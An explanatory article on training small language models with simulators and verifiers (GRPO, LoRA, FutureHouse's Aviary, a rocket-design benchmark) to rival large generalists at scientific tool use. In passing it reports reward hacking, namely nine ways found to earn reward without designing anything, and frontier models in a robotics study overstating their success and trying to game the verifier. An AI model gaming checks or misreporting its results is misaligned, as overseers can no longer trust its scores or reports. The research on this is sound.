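# Can a small specialised model match a large general one at using scientific and engineering tools?

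## The claim, and how a small model learns from a simulator

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Its size is the number of adjustable values, called parameters, that it contains. The leading models have more than a trillion parameters, according to *LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman, 2025), while a model with a few billion fits on one graphics card. Models of either size can operate software. The model writes a command, a program runs it, and the result is added to the text the model reads before it writes again.

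Scientists and engineers can connect a model to their simulators in this way. The easy choice is a generalist, a large model trained for many tasks, which they use without further training. The alternative is a specialist, a small model trained further on one task or one narrow family of tasks. Some researchers argue that the specialist is often good enough. They claim that post-training (any training after the initial training on text) closes much of the gap between a small model and a generalist on narrow tool-use tasks where a program can score attempts reliably and with little compute.

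"Much of the gap" can be a number:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{s_{\text{after}} - s_{\text{before}}}{s_{\text{generalist}} - s_{\text{before}}}$$

where each *s* is a success rate on the same test problems. An early case comes from mathematics. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that went from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, after reinforcement learning. GPT-4 scored 52.9%, so the training closed about 80% of the gap. On the easier GSM8K word problems the same sum gives 58%. But the gap was to GPT-4, which many models have since overtaken, and a fraction like this means little unless the generalist's name and date travel with it.

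Some papers make much broader versions of the claim. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, makes small models the default for most software agents and keeps large ones as a fallback for the hardest cases. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper hosted by Nvidia, calls small models "sufficiently powerful" and necessarily cheaper for most of the calls that agents make. These claims cover a whole industry, so the narrower claim about scientific and engineering tools is easier to test, provided its terms are clearly defined.

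### What the words cover

A small model has roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters. Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, falls in this range, while the 32-billion-parameter version, Qwen3-32B, is too large. The boundary is a convention that changes over time. The Nvidia position paper defines a model as small if it runs at a useful speed on a consumer device, which in 2025 included most models below 10 billion parameters.

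A narrow task holds nearly everything fixed and varies a few numbers. *NeutronGym* (Ding and Do, 2026) presents a set of simulated problems in the design of neutron instruments, the beamlines that physicists use to study materials. Within a family of problems, the instrument's layout stays the same, and the model sets two or three parameters so that the beam meets each problem's targets. Designing an instrument from scratch, with a free choice of components and their order, would be a wide task, and none of the scored problems requires it. A narrow task can still be hard. The untrained Qwen3-8B failed most of the problems in the family used for most of the training.

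Tool use comes in three forms. First, a model can make a function call by writing the function's name and arguments in a fixed format. NeutronGym has 22 such functions, including ones for placing a component, running the simulation and reading the results. A call with a misspelled parameter fails immediately and returns a suggested correction. Second, a model can write a tool's whole input file. McStas, the simulator behind NeutronGym, reads a text file that lists every component along the beam, and one syntax error can make the whole file unusable. Neither Qwen3-8B nor Qwen3-32B ever produced a readable file when asked to write it in one go, although each rebuilt at least one published instrument through function calls. Third, a model can write code that a tool runs, such as a database query in SQL. Working through a mathematics word problem in prose is not tool use, even if a program marks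 the final answer.

Ding and Do compile each family of problems once, after which a simulation takes about 33 milliseconds. Their training data held about 2,810 decision points, and the model made eight attempts at a point each time training visited it. Running one simulation for each of the 22,480 attempts in a full pass would take a single processor core about twelve minutes. If each simulation took an hour, the same pass would take more than two and a half years.

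A task is verifiable when a program, called a verifier, can score an attempt and tell success from failure without human or model judgement. For example, the simulator McStas traces neutron rays through the design, and the grader compares what arrives with the targets. Filtering financial documents for what matters to an investor is narrow too, but no program can compute the right answer, so *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had to rely on labels from experts.

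Database queries fall in between. The usual check runs the model's query and a reference query and compares the results, but *Putting Task Expertise into RL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) points out that two queries can return the same rows and still mean different things. If a check has a flaw like this, training will teach the model to exploit it. Ding and Do tested their own scoring for such flaws before relying on it and found nine ways to earn reward without designing anything. It is therefore important to include a no-model baseline, which attempts the task with a fixed answer, a simple rule or a classical optimizer instead of a language model. If the baseline does as well as the specialist, the specialist's score is not evidence of a skill that needed a language model.

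### Four meanings of "match"

The plainest meaning of "match" is equal success per attempt. Each model gets one try at each held-out instance, a test problem not used in training, and the experimenters compare the shares solved. Even this comparison can mislead if the generalist is weak. Moore (2026), in *Journal Club*, reports a preprint from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University in which Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters beat the far larger Llama 4 Maverick at choosing several tools for a job. Maverick dates from April 2025. Through function calls, it passed none of NeutronGym's 16 scored tasks built from published instruments, while Claude Sonnet 5 passed five. Beating Maverick shows that size alone does not determine which model uses tools better, but it does not show that an 8-billion-parameter model matches the best generalists of late 2026.

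A specialist can also match with retries. The measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If attempts were independent, a model that solves 70% of problems per attempt would reach

$$1 - (1 - 0.7)^3 \approx 97\%$$

in three tries. They rarely are. A model that always solves the same 70% of problems and never solves the rest has a pass@3 of 70%. Retries also help only where a verifier is at hand when the model is in use, since something has to pick out the attempt that worked.

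A small model can also match a large one by having an equal cost per success, which is the price of an attempt divided by the success rate. *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, 2026) uses a similar economic measure on a banking benchmark. It achieves its result without training the models, by adapting the instructions to each model and, in one configuration, sending difficult situations to a larger one. The 7% excludes developers' time.

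The most demanding meaning of "match" is equal performance outside the training range, such as on problems with larger parameters than any in training, with a tool that returns errors, or with a changed format. A specialist can match a generalist in the first sense and still fall well short in this one. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) tested several reinforcement-trained tool models under disturbances of this sort. LoopTool-8B, with 8 billion parameters, scored 0.71 under clean conditions, 0.44 when servers returned errors and 0.37 when the format of the tools changed. The 32-billion-parameter version also lost about 0.25 when servers returned errors, so small size probably doesn't fully explain the drop.

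### One turn of the training loop

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its own attempts. *Training a 4B model to produce 81% faster query plans than Postgres* (Bansal, 2026) shows one cycle of this process for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, with the database program Postgres in place of a simulator.

The prompt contains a database query that counts the titles linked to the film company Toho. The model writes four attempts, each a short hint about how Postgres should go about combining the tables. Postgres runs the query under each hint and compares the time with its own default plan, which took 118 milliseconds:

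| Time with the model's hint | Reward |
|---|---|
| 96 ms | +0.21 |
| 74 ms | +0.47 |
| 163 ms | −0.32 |
| 131 ms | −0.10 |

The rewards fit the natural logarithm of the speed-up. The training program then adjusts the model's weights so that hints like the one that led to the 74-millisecond run become more likely and hints like the one that led to the 163-millisecond run become less likely. The updated model writes the next round of attempts.

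The four attempts differ because the program draws each token at random, using the probabilities the model computes for every possible next token. On longer tasks, an attempt is a whole exchange. In *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025), the model writes some reasoning and one or more tool calls, a program runs the calls and appends the results, and the model continues from there. The score may come at the end or after each step.

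Training a model with a simulator is attractive because it requires only a way to measure how good an answer is, so nobody has to supply the correct one.

### Learning by imitation

Supervised fine-tuning is the older method and does need answers. Given a prompt *x* and an example answer made of tokens *y*₁ to *y*_T, it adjusts the parameters θ to raise

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

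which is the log of the probability that the model would write the example token by token. The examples may come from people, from a stronger model, or from the small model's own successful attempts.

*DeepSeekMath* compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Both methods adjust the log-probabilities of tokens, but they scale the adjustments by different multipliers. In supervised fine-tuning the multiplier is 1 for every token of every example, even the irrelevant parts. In reinforcement learning it depends on the score and can be negative, so the model also learns what to avoid.

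Training a model to imitate examples has had mixed results on tool tasks. Qian and colleagues report a 15% gain for reinforcement learning over supervised fine-tuning. When Ding and Do fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on its own successes, it got worse. They attribute this to the examples teaching moves that were right in situations the model already handled but wrong in the others.

Reinforcement learning has the opposite weakness, because a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. Many researchers therefore use imitation first, until some of the model's attempts succeed. Rainone, Bakker and Memisevic (2025), in *Replacing thinking with tool usage enables reasoning in small language models*, taught models of 1 to 8 billion parameters to repair Python programs through a simple text editor. They took correct programs, damaged each in one to five places, and recorded the edits that would undo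 the damage. This produced 35,223 training demonstrations, none of them written by a human or a stronger model. They then used reinforcement learning on harder broken programs, with unit tests as the verifier. Models of up to 3 billion parameters did better with the editor than when they answered directly. Training them to reason in prose brought no such improvement. Rainone and colleagues attribute the difference to the tool itself, because short commands leave fewer ways to go wrong and each edit can be scored separately.

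### Changing a few of the weights

Either kind of training can update all of a model's parameters, but most projects of this size avoid that. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves each weight matrix *W* as it was and adds a correction:

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

Here γ is a constant, and *B* and *A* are thin matrices whose shared inner dimension is called the rank. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 32, *B* and *A* together hold 262,144, or 1.6% as many, and training changes only these. *B* starts at zero, so the model initially behaves as it did before. The trained pair is called an adapter, and it is stored as a small file that a server can load on top of the original model alongside many other adapters.

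Schulman tested whether such small adapters can hold what a model needs to learn, using ranks from 1 to 512. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, adapters did as well as full training even at rank 1. In supervised fine-tuning, they matched full training until the dataset exceeded the adapter's capacity. Adapters on the attention layers alone did clearly worse than adapters throughout the network. Each training pass with LoRA takes a little over two-thirds of the computation of full training, and LoRA also uses much less memory. Ding and Do used rank 32, and Rainone and colleagues also trained only adapters, so results for small specialists often come from LoRA.

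### GRPO: scoring attempts against each other

A reward of 0.4 means little by itself. On a hard problem it may be the best the model has ever done, and on an easy one it may be a blunder. Earlier reinforcement learning for language models used a method called PPO, which trains a second network, typically of similar size, to predict the reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which drops the second network and takes the average of several attempts at the same prompt as the expectation. For attempt *i* with reward *r*ᵢ, the advantage is

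$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

with both statistics taken over the group.

If four attempts earn rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.141. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of about −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. (Software that divides the sum of squared differences by three instead of four gets ±1.22.) The update makes every token of the last attempt more likely and every token of the first less likely, while the middle two contribute nothing. The full method also limits how much credit a single update can gain by shifting any token's probability, and it penalises the model for drifting far from a reference copy.

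If all four attempts fail under a pass/fail reward, the rewards are all 0, so every difference from the mean is zero and so is the standard deviation. Qian and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so each advantage is zero rather than undefined. The model therefore learns nothing from the four simulator runs. The same happens when all four attempts succeed.

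Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out how often this happens. With pass/fail rewards, a model that solves a problem with probability *p* produces a unanimous group of *G* attempts with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

A group of eight attempts gives no learning signal if all eight succeed or all eight fail. The chance of this is under 1% when the model succeeds half the time, 66% when it succeeds one time in twenty, and 92% when it succeeds one time in a hundred. Bay and Yearick also proved that, for pass/fail rewards, the strength of the update equals the group's standard deviation, which is largest for an even split and zero for a unanimous group. Across a dataset of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates, they put the share of groups of eight that give no signal at 44%. Larger groups give more signal but require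 more attempts. Getting 95% of the signal that an unlimited group would give takes 11 attempts on a problem the model solves half the time and 69 on one it solves 5% of the time.

This bears directly on small models, which often start near zero on a scientific tool.

### Partial credit

The usual remedy is to give attempts partial credit for getting closer to success. If success requires a reward of 1.0, the four earlier attempts, with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, have all failed. Under a pass/fail reward, all four would score zero and the model would learn nothing from them. Partial credit gives them advantages ranging from −1.41 to +1.41, so the model can learn to favour the better attempts.

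Qian and colleagues built a reward of this kind for function calls. It compares the model's call with a known correct one and gives credit for the tool name, the argument names and the argument values. Say the correct call has two arguments, and the model picks the right tool and both argument names but gets one value wrong. The call earns 1 point for the tool, 1 for the argument names and 1 of 2 for the values, so 3 out of 4. The formula rescales this to 1.5 on a range from −3 to 3, and a well-formed output adds 1.

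Training a model with a simulator doesn't require a reference tool call to compare its output against. Ding and Do give credit in steps for a valid set of parameters, a simulation that finishes and usable measurements, and then continuously for how close the beam comes to its targets. When they switched to pass/fail scoring, most of the specialised model's gain disappeared.

Partial credit has its own problems, some of which come from the GRPO formula. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a group with rewards 0.39, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.41 gets the same advantages as the group above, ±1.41, though its spread is twenty times smaller. If a difference of 0.01 is just noise in the simulation, the model learns from it as strongly as from a real difference. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division. Researchers also haven't agreed on how finely to divide the credit. *MATCH* (2026) lists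 tool-training methods that keep pass/fail rewards, methods that add up credit for separate parts of a call, and one that changes its strictness during training. Finally, giving credit for steps that do not lead towards a working design rewards the model for stopping at one of them.

### Why it might work, and why it might not

The best reason to expect the claim to hold is that a model may be able to learn a narrow skill by training very few parameters. Schulman estimates that an attempt with a single score at the end conveys about one bit of information. Ten thousand problems with 32 attempts each then give 320,000 bits, while even the smallest adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has 3 million parameters. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to raise the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K by training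 just 13 parameters. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 parameters reached 83%.

Thirteen numbers seem too few to teach a model arithmetic, so the training more likely brought out an ability the model already had. Morris and colleagues mention that the initial training of Qwen models may have included similar problems, and models from the Llama family needed larger updates. This could help or hinder a small model learning to use scientific tools, since its initial training may have included plenty of school mathematics but almost nothing about neutron guides.

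The other reason is practice, because a simulator with a problem generator can supply unlimited exercises in the tasks the specialist will do. The Nvidia position paper adds that an agent's instructions already restrict a general model to a small part of its abilities, so a small model trained for that part should be enough.

The same paper sets out the opposing view, that a large model will always beat a small one of the same generation on any single language task. The claim is compatible with this view only because it compares a small model that has trained on the task with a large one that has not, and a large enough generalist may not need the training. In 2026, Ding and Do tested frontier models on the family of problems they had trained their specialist on, and the models solved nearly all of them without that training. The work on tiny updates also supports the opposing view. Morris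 and colleagues found that larger models need smaller changes to get most of the benefit of post-training, so someone could post-train the large model too.

Users often cannot change a generalist's weights, but they can give it access to the simulator. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026) describes Claude Opus 5.5 practising on 11 simulated robot tasks with its weights fixed, keeping what it learned in the text it read. It improved, and did so faster when it had access to the simulator's internal state. After this practice, it could perform better with only the information a real robot would have. So a specialist's lead over a generalist that gets one attempt and no simulator may disappear once both can practise. Frontier models also often overstated their success in these tasks, and some tried to game the verifier.

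## Molecular biology and literature tasks: an early 8-billion-parameter agent

On 31 December 2024 FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, announced that it had trained small open models to beat frontier models and biologists with PhDs at reasoning about DNA constructs and answering questions from the scientific literature. Narayanan, Braza and colleagues (2024) started from Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, and reported in *Aviary* that inference costs were up to 100 times lower.

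Aviary is a set of environments in which a language model can practise. An environment is a program that tracks the state of a task, gives the model tools, runs its tool calls and computes the reward. The model receives only the text returned by each call, not the whole state, so it has to decide what to look up next as well as what to answer. Two of the five original environments cover school mathematics and general-knowledge questions. The other three cover the scientific tasks of molecular cloning, literature research and making proteins more stable. For cloning and literature research, FutureHouse used questions from LAB-Bench, a multiple-choice benchmark it had released earlier in 2024 and had also used to test professional biologists.

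### One question, call by call

Molecular cloning means inserting a piece of DNA into a carrier, usually a small ring of DNA called a plasmid, so that bacteria will copy it. Much of the planning involves working out where enzymes will cut the DNA. The enzyme EcoRI, for example, cuts at the sequence GAATTC.

Take an invented question of the kind LAB-Bench asks. EcoRI cuts a plasmid 5,000 letters long. How long is the shortest piece: 700, 900, 1,200, 1,600 or 2,200 letters? Every Aviary environment has two core functions, reset and step, which NVIDIA's *How to Train Scientific Agents with Reinforcement Learning* describes, and a run could go like this:

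1. The reset function loads the plasmid and returns the question with a list of tools.
2. The agent calls a search tool with the plasmid's name and the enzyme's name. The step function runs the search and returns three cut positions: 700, 1,900 and 4,100.
3. The agent calls a digestion tool and marks the plasmid as circular. Three lengths come back: 1,200, 2,200 and 1,600.
4. The agent submits 1,200. The environment compares this with the stored answer, returns a reward of 1 and ends the run.

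In the third step, an agent can easily forget to mark the plasmid as circular. Three cuts divide a ring into three pieces but a straight strand into four, so the agent will then get 700 as its shortest piece, which is one of the wrong options. The tools do all the searching and counting over 5,000 letters. The model only has to choose the calls, fill in the arguments and stop at the right point, and it is quite plausible that 8 billion parameters are enough for that.

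The literature task leaves more to the agent's judgement. *Training reasoning models and agents for drug discovery* (White, 2026) includes an example question about roughly what percentage of fruit flies with a certain mutation complete their development, with six figures to choose from. The agent has to search for the right paper, follow citations if the first results don't help, collect passages and pick an answer. The tools come from PaperQA, FutureHouse's literature system. Some call a separate language model to summarise passages, so the trained agent does not do all the reading.

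### Training on successful runs

Narayanan and colleagues tried many optimisers and agent designs, and the simplest approach worked best. The model first imitates successful runs, so that it can use the tools at all. It then attempts the training questions many times. A program discards the runs that ended in a wrong answer, and supervised fine-tuning on the rest produces a better model, which makes the next round of attempts. This loop is usually called expert iteration.

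If *R*(τ) is 1 for a successful run τ and 0 for a failed one, each round of training raises

$$\sum_{\tau} R(\tau)\,\log \pi_\theta(\tau)$$

where the log-probability covers only the tokens the model wrote and not the tools' replies. At the start of a round, this gives the same update as the most basic form of reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward. The difference from GRPO is that failed runs get a multiplier of zero instead of a negative one.

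The method is biased towards easy questions. If the model solves an easy question nine times in ten and a hard one once in ten, then after ten attempts at each, the training data will typically hold nine examples of the easy question and one of the hard one. This may partly explain why fine-tuning Ding and Do's neutron-instrument model on its own successes made it worse.

With six-option multiple-choice questions, the filter also keeps the one in six guesses that happen to be right. If a model solves 30% of the questions and guesses on the rest, about 42% of its runs will pass the filter, and more than a quarter of those will be lucky guesses.

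### Majority voting

At test time, FutureHouse could run the same question through the agent several times and take the most common answer:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

Here *a*ᵢ is the answer from attempt *i*, and the sum counts the votes for each option. Voting needs no verifier when the model is in use, unlike the retries behind pass@k. Narayanan and colleagues found that voting gave strong gains.

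The gain depends on how an agent's errors are spread across questions. If an agent has an independent 60% chance of being right on each attempt at every question, five votes raise its accuracy to at least 68%, and 101 votes to about 98%. As with retries, there is no gain if an agent averages 60% because it always solves the same questions and always fails the rest. Voting can even do harm, because an agent that overlooks that the plasmid is circular in six attempts out of ten will usually vote for the wrong answer, 700.

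Voting also suits multiple-choice questions, because the votes can only split over a few options. It would be much less useful for designing primers, the short pieces of DNA that mark where copying begins. Many designs can be correct, so ten good attempts might produce ten different answers with one vote each.

A score with voting therefore reflects both what the model learned and the gain from extra computing. FutureHouse made a similar point about a general model, noting that o1, OpenAI's 2024 reasoning model, had passed human performance on one LAB-Bench task "only with consensus sampling". In a fair comparison, both models have the same number of votes or the same budget.

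The small model's clearest advantage is cost, although the hundredfold figure covers only inference, the cost of the tokens an agent reads and writes while it works. It leaves out training and the labour of building the environments. Voting also shrinks the saving quickly. If one attempt costs 1 cent with the specialist and $1 with the generalist, 32 votes from the specialist cost 32 cents, and the ratio falls from 100 to about 3.

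### A generalist with tools

FutureHouse also ran a general model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in its environments. It did very well, which the team found remarkable given how many complex tools and steps were involved. So a good part of the performance comes from the tools, whichever model is using them.

The US and UK governments' AI safety institutes (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) published an evaluation of the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet about six weeks before the Aviary announcement. Without tools, the model scored well below human experts on every LAB-Bench category the US institute tried except reading tables. With tools, it beat them on SeqQA, which covers DNA and protein sequences, with a score that Narayanan and colleagues give as 0.87. This is hard to reconcile with FutureHouse's account that o1 was the only model to have passed humans on any LAB-Bench task before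 its own agents did. On sequence questions, at least, a general model with tools had outperformed human experts before the specialist did, so the specialist could add only a lower price and perhaps a few more points.

A difference of a few percentage points in accuracy is hard to establish on tests of this size. The public part of LAB-Bench has 600 sequence questions and 199 literature questions, and any used for training cannot also be used for held-out testing. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points on 200 questions and 5.7 on 50.

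The sequence questions are also formulaic. The specialist has practised on the same types of question with different DNA, whereas the generalist has not. This advantage is legitimate under the claim, but it limits what the result means. Narayanan and colleagues acknowledged that their agents do not generalise between tasks and that each environment is specific to its task. They also wrote that nobody should compare the scores directly with safety assessments of frontier models.

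### Later generalists on the same kind of test

LAB-Bench has since become so easy for the best models that it no longer separates them. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) cites several results on parts of the benchmark that are close to the maximum score or better than human performance. According to Scripps AI Enablement, Biomni, a general-purpose biomedical agent from 2025, matched or exceeded experts on LAB-Bench's sequence questions.

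Laurent and colleagues built a harder successor with more than 1,900 tasks and replaced multiple choice with open answers, which removes most lucky guesses. The new set of sequence questions has 20 types with 20 variants each, and every type has its own verifier. When a model designs primers, for instance, a program simulates the copying reaction with them. Another 14 tasks require a complete cloning protocol in a small formal language, and a program then simulates the protocol. Models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on the new benchmark than on the original.

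In March 2026 data from Edison Scientific's *LABBench2* leaderboard, GPT-5.2 Pro led the literature questions with 0.851. Claude Opus 4.6 led the sequence questions with a mean score of 0.442 and the cloning protocols with 0.357. An earlier version of the leaderboard, which did not rank by mean score, had Gemini 3 Pro ahead on both sequence questions and cloning protocols, with 0.525 and 0.429. These scores cannot be compared with the 2024 ones because the questions are harder. By these scores, general models of early 2026 were strong at finding facts in papers but still unreliable at exact work on DNA.

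Tools helped greatly with the DNA work, and Laurent and colleagues call them a "great equalizer" across models. This is encouraging for small models, since model size matters less when a program does the exact work. Specialised training also has less to add in that case. Tools helped little when models had to fetch the sequences from databases themselves, and every model did badly on those tasks.

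Some of the low scores reflect refusals rather than a lack of skill. Inspect Evals' *LABBench2* page reported a re-run of GPT-5.2 in June 2026 in which the model solved 4 of the 14 cloning tasks and declined about 40% of them on biosecurity grounds. It solved roughly half of those it attempted. With so few tasks, the standard error was 12.5 percentage points.

Newer generalists have overtaken all of these. On BioMysteryBench, a different benchmark that requires whole bioinformatics investigations, Vals AI (2026) ranked Claude Sonnet 5.5 first in November, with 81.1% at $2.95 per test. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.5 points lower at $0.37 per test. A specialist's claimed saving therefore depends heavily on which generalist it is compared with, since two with nearly equal accuracy can differ eightfold in price.

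Specialisation can also bring small gains to a model that is already large. OpenAI's life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, scored 27.5% on a medicinal chemistry test against 25.1% for the general GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind*. In genomics it scored 21.6% against 20.4%, with 31% fewer tokens.

### What FutureHouse trained next

FutureHouse's 2025 chemistry model, ether0, has 24 billion parameters, too many to count as small, and its chemistry training did not involve tools. It takes a question about a molecule, reasons in English and answers with a structure. It is relevant here because of the rewards used to train it. White lists 577,790 examples across 17 tasks, and some of the largest tasks have no single right answer. In one, the model must change a molecule's solubility by a set amount while keeping its core intact. Ordinary code can check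 the core, and a machine-learning model estimates the solubility. Chemistry can therefore supply checkable rewards without a physical simulator. However, a learned estimate is a weaker check than a calculation, because a model in training may find molecules that the estimate gets wrong.

White also writes that this kind of training "can learn from zero accuracy". With GRPO and a pass/fail reward, the model still needs some initial successes to learn from, which might come from an earlier round of imitation or a rare lucky attempt.

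*Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (2025) reports that the intensive reinforcement learning used to specialise the model removed the base model's general ability to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The team did not expect good results on inorganic chemistry, because the model had trained mainly on organic molecules. They left combining chemical reasoning with tool calls to future work.

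Aviary is still in use, but mostly with larger models. Anthropic's *FutureHouse powers scientific discovery agents with Claude* describes two FutureHouse agents that run on Claude inside Aviary. Phoenix is a chemistry agent, and Owl checks whether a research idea is new. Edison Scientific, which FutureHouse spun off in 2025, also trains its agents in Aviary. *Accelerating Science at Scale* (Laurent, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses GRPO to train models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

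One of Edison's agents analyses biological data by editing a computational notebook cell by cell. A notebook can grow longer than a model can process at once, so at each step the agent is given only the instruction, its earlier actions and the current notebook. Edison also changed GRPO to compare single steps instead of whole runs, which allows a reward at every step. NVIDIA's worked example for the same software uses a model with 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token. The model is too big to count as small, but it uses about as much computation per token as a small one.

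White now favours agents that only write and run code, with no special tools, because connecting a new program then mostly means writing more code. Such an agent would answer the plasmid question with a few lines of Python.

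## Rocket design with a flight simulator

A rocket design can't be graded against a stored answer, as a LAB-Bench question can, because many different rockets can reach a given height. The only way to score a design is to fly it or simulate the flight. *LLMs for Engineering* (Simonds, 2025) used a flight simulator to train Qwen2.5 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. The trained model beat the best scores of every general model in the study and of a person with several years' experience of university rocketry competitions. But it probably learned to produce one good rocket for each task rather than to design rockets in general.

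The simulator, RocketPy, calculates how a rocket moves and turns from launch to landing, including the parachute descent. In documented test flights, its predictions of apogee (the highest point of the flight) were off by less than 2%. Simonds connected it to language models to create RocketBench, which has two tasks. In the first, the rocket should reach an apogee of 3,048 m (10,000 feet), as in one category of the Spaceport America Cup, a student competition. In the second, it should land at a target 4,000 m from the pad along each of two axes, about 5.7 km away in a straight line.

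### The design file and its score

The model writes a design file with 28 settings. It chooses a motor from a list, with prices from $65 to $1,250 in the sample prompt. It also sets the size and material of the body, nose, fins and tail, the areas of two parachutes, and the angle and compass heading of the launch rail. Design-rule checks then reject impossible rockets, such as one whose motor is wider or longer than its body. RocketPy simulates the flights of the rest, while added code calculates the cost and whether the structure would break.

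The prompt gives the wind conditions, the motor specifications, one example design and the code that computes the score, but no results from earlier flights. The model therefore answers only once in each training attempt. It reasons in prose, writes the file and gets a score.

For the altitude task, the reward is

$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{altitude}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{structure}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{drift}} + 0.15\,R_{\text{cost}} + 0.15\,R_{\text{landing}}$$

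where each component runs from 0 to 1. Take an invented rocket that costs $500, climbs to 2,743 m and lands intact 686 m from the pad at 10 m/s:

| Component | How the score falls | Component score | Points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | by the percentage missed, here 10% | 0.90 | 45.0 |
| Structure | to 0 if the rocket breaks | 1.00 | 10.0 |
| Drift | to 0 at 914 m from the pad | 0.25 | 2.5 |
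| Cost | to 0 at $1,000 | 0.50 | 7.5 |
| Landing speed | to 0 at 25 m/s | 0.60 | 9.0 |
| Total | | | 74.0 |

The scoring components conflict with each other. Coming down from 2,743 m at 10 m/s takes about four and a half minutes, and the sample prompt's 5 m/s wind carries the rocket about 1,370 m in that time. To land only 686 m away, the rocket must have leaned into the wind at launch. A parachute large enough to halve the landing speed would earn 3 more points but would also double the drift. Saving $100 earns as many points as getting 91 m closer to the target altitude. Every component except structure gives partial credit.

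In the landing task, accuracy counts for 75%, structure for 15%, and cost and landing speed for 5% each. (The printed formula gives structure only 5%, which would cap the total at 90. Some of the reported scores are higher than that, so the 15% in the text is probably right.)

### Scores on the two tasks

Simonds trained the model with GRPO for 50 steps on the altitude task and 84 on the landing task, with 64 designs per step. The newest of the four general models was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. The table leaves out the two weakest, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o.

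| | Altitude, average | Altitude, best | Landing, average | Landing, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, first training step | 19 | | 2 | |
| Qwen2.5 7B, last training step | 76 | 79.98 | 94 | 95.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.14 | 75.73 | 28.54 | about 69 |
| o1 | 60.57 | about 69 | 31.21 | 71.78 |
| Human | | 76.57 | | 91.6 |

The generalists' averages come from ten separate attempts. Their best scores come from revising a design over several rounds, with all earlier designs and flight results in the prompt. Claude needed 30 rounds to reach 75.73. The human started at 44.27 on altitude, well below Claude's first design, and reached 76.57 by the fifth attempt. The specialist's best landing was 12 m from the target.

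Simonds's headline comparison uses best scores, which depend heavily on the number of attempts. On the landing task, for example, o1 averaged 31.21, but its best of ten attempts scored 60.11. The averages are better evidence, and they also favour the specialist. By the end of training, its typical altitude design scored about as high as the best from Claude or the human, and its typical landing design scored three times as high as o1's typical one.

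Some of the gain came from learning to write a file that works at all. On the landing task, any rocket that stays intact earns 15 points, even if it flies straight up and comes back down on the pad. The first designs averaged 2 points, so at most about one in seven flew intact.

### One good rocket, or skill at designing rockets

Simonds appears to have trained and scored the specialist on the same target altitude in the first task and the same landing point in the second. The results include no held-out altitudes or landing points.

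Let *c* stand for the conditions in the prompt (the target, the wind and the available motors) and *x* for a design. Optimizing one instance means finding the best design for a single set of conditions *c*₀ within a budget of *B* attempts:

$$\max_{t \le B} R(x_t, c_0)$$

Learning a skill means training a model that does well on average over many sets of conditions *D*, including ones it has not seen:

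$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim D}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c)}\,[R(x, c)]$$

In the first case, nobody needs the model once the search is over. A saved copy of the specialist's best altitude design would score 79.98 every time, which is higher than the specialist's average.

Optimizing the solution to a single problem is a respectable goal in engineering. *Frontier-Eng* (2026) is a benchmark of 47 such problems, where an agent starts with a working design and improves it within a fixed budget. Training a model on the one problem it has to solve is also legitimate, and Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) do so openly in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*. They want one excellent solution rather than a good average, so they changed the training objective to favour the best attempts. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains only a small model that decides what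 to change in a solution, while a separate model with fixed weights makes the change. Simonds instead used ordinary GRPO, which raises the average score, on what seems to be a single problem, and then compared the best scores.

A simple test, with no retraining, would help show whether the model has learned to aim or has memorised one rocket design. Someone could move the landing target to the opposite side of the pad, 8,000 m from its old position, and ask the trained model for a new design. If the model has learned to aim, it will change the launch heading; otherwise, its memorised rocket will land near the old target and lose all 75 points for accuracy.

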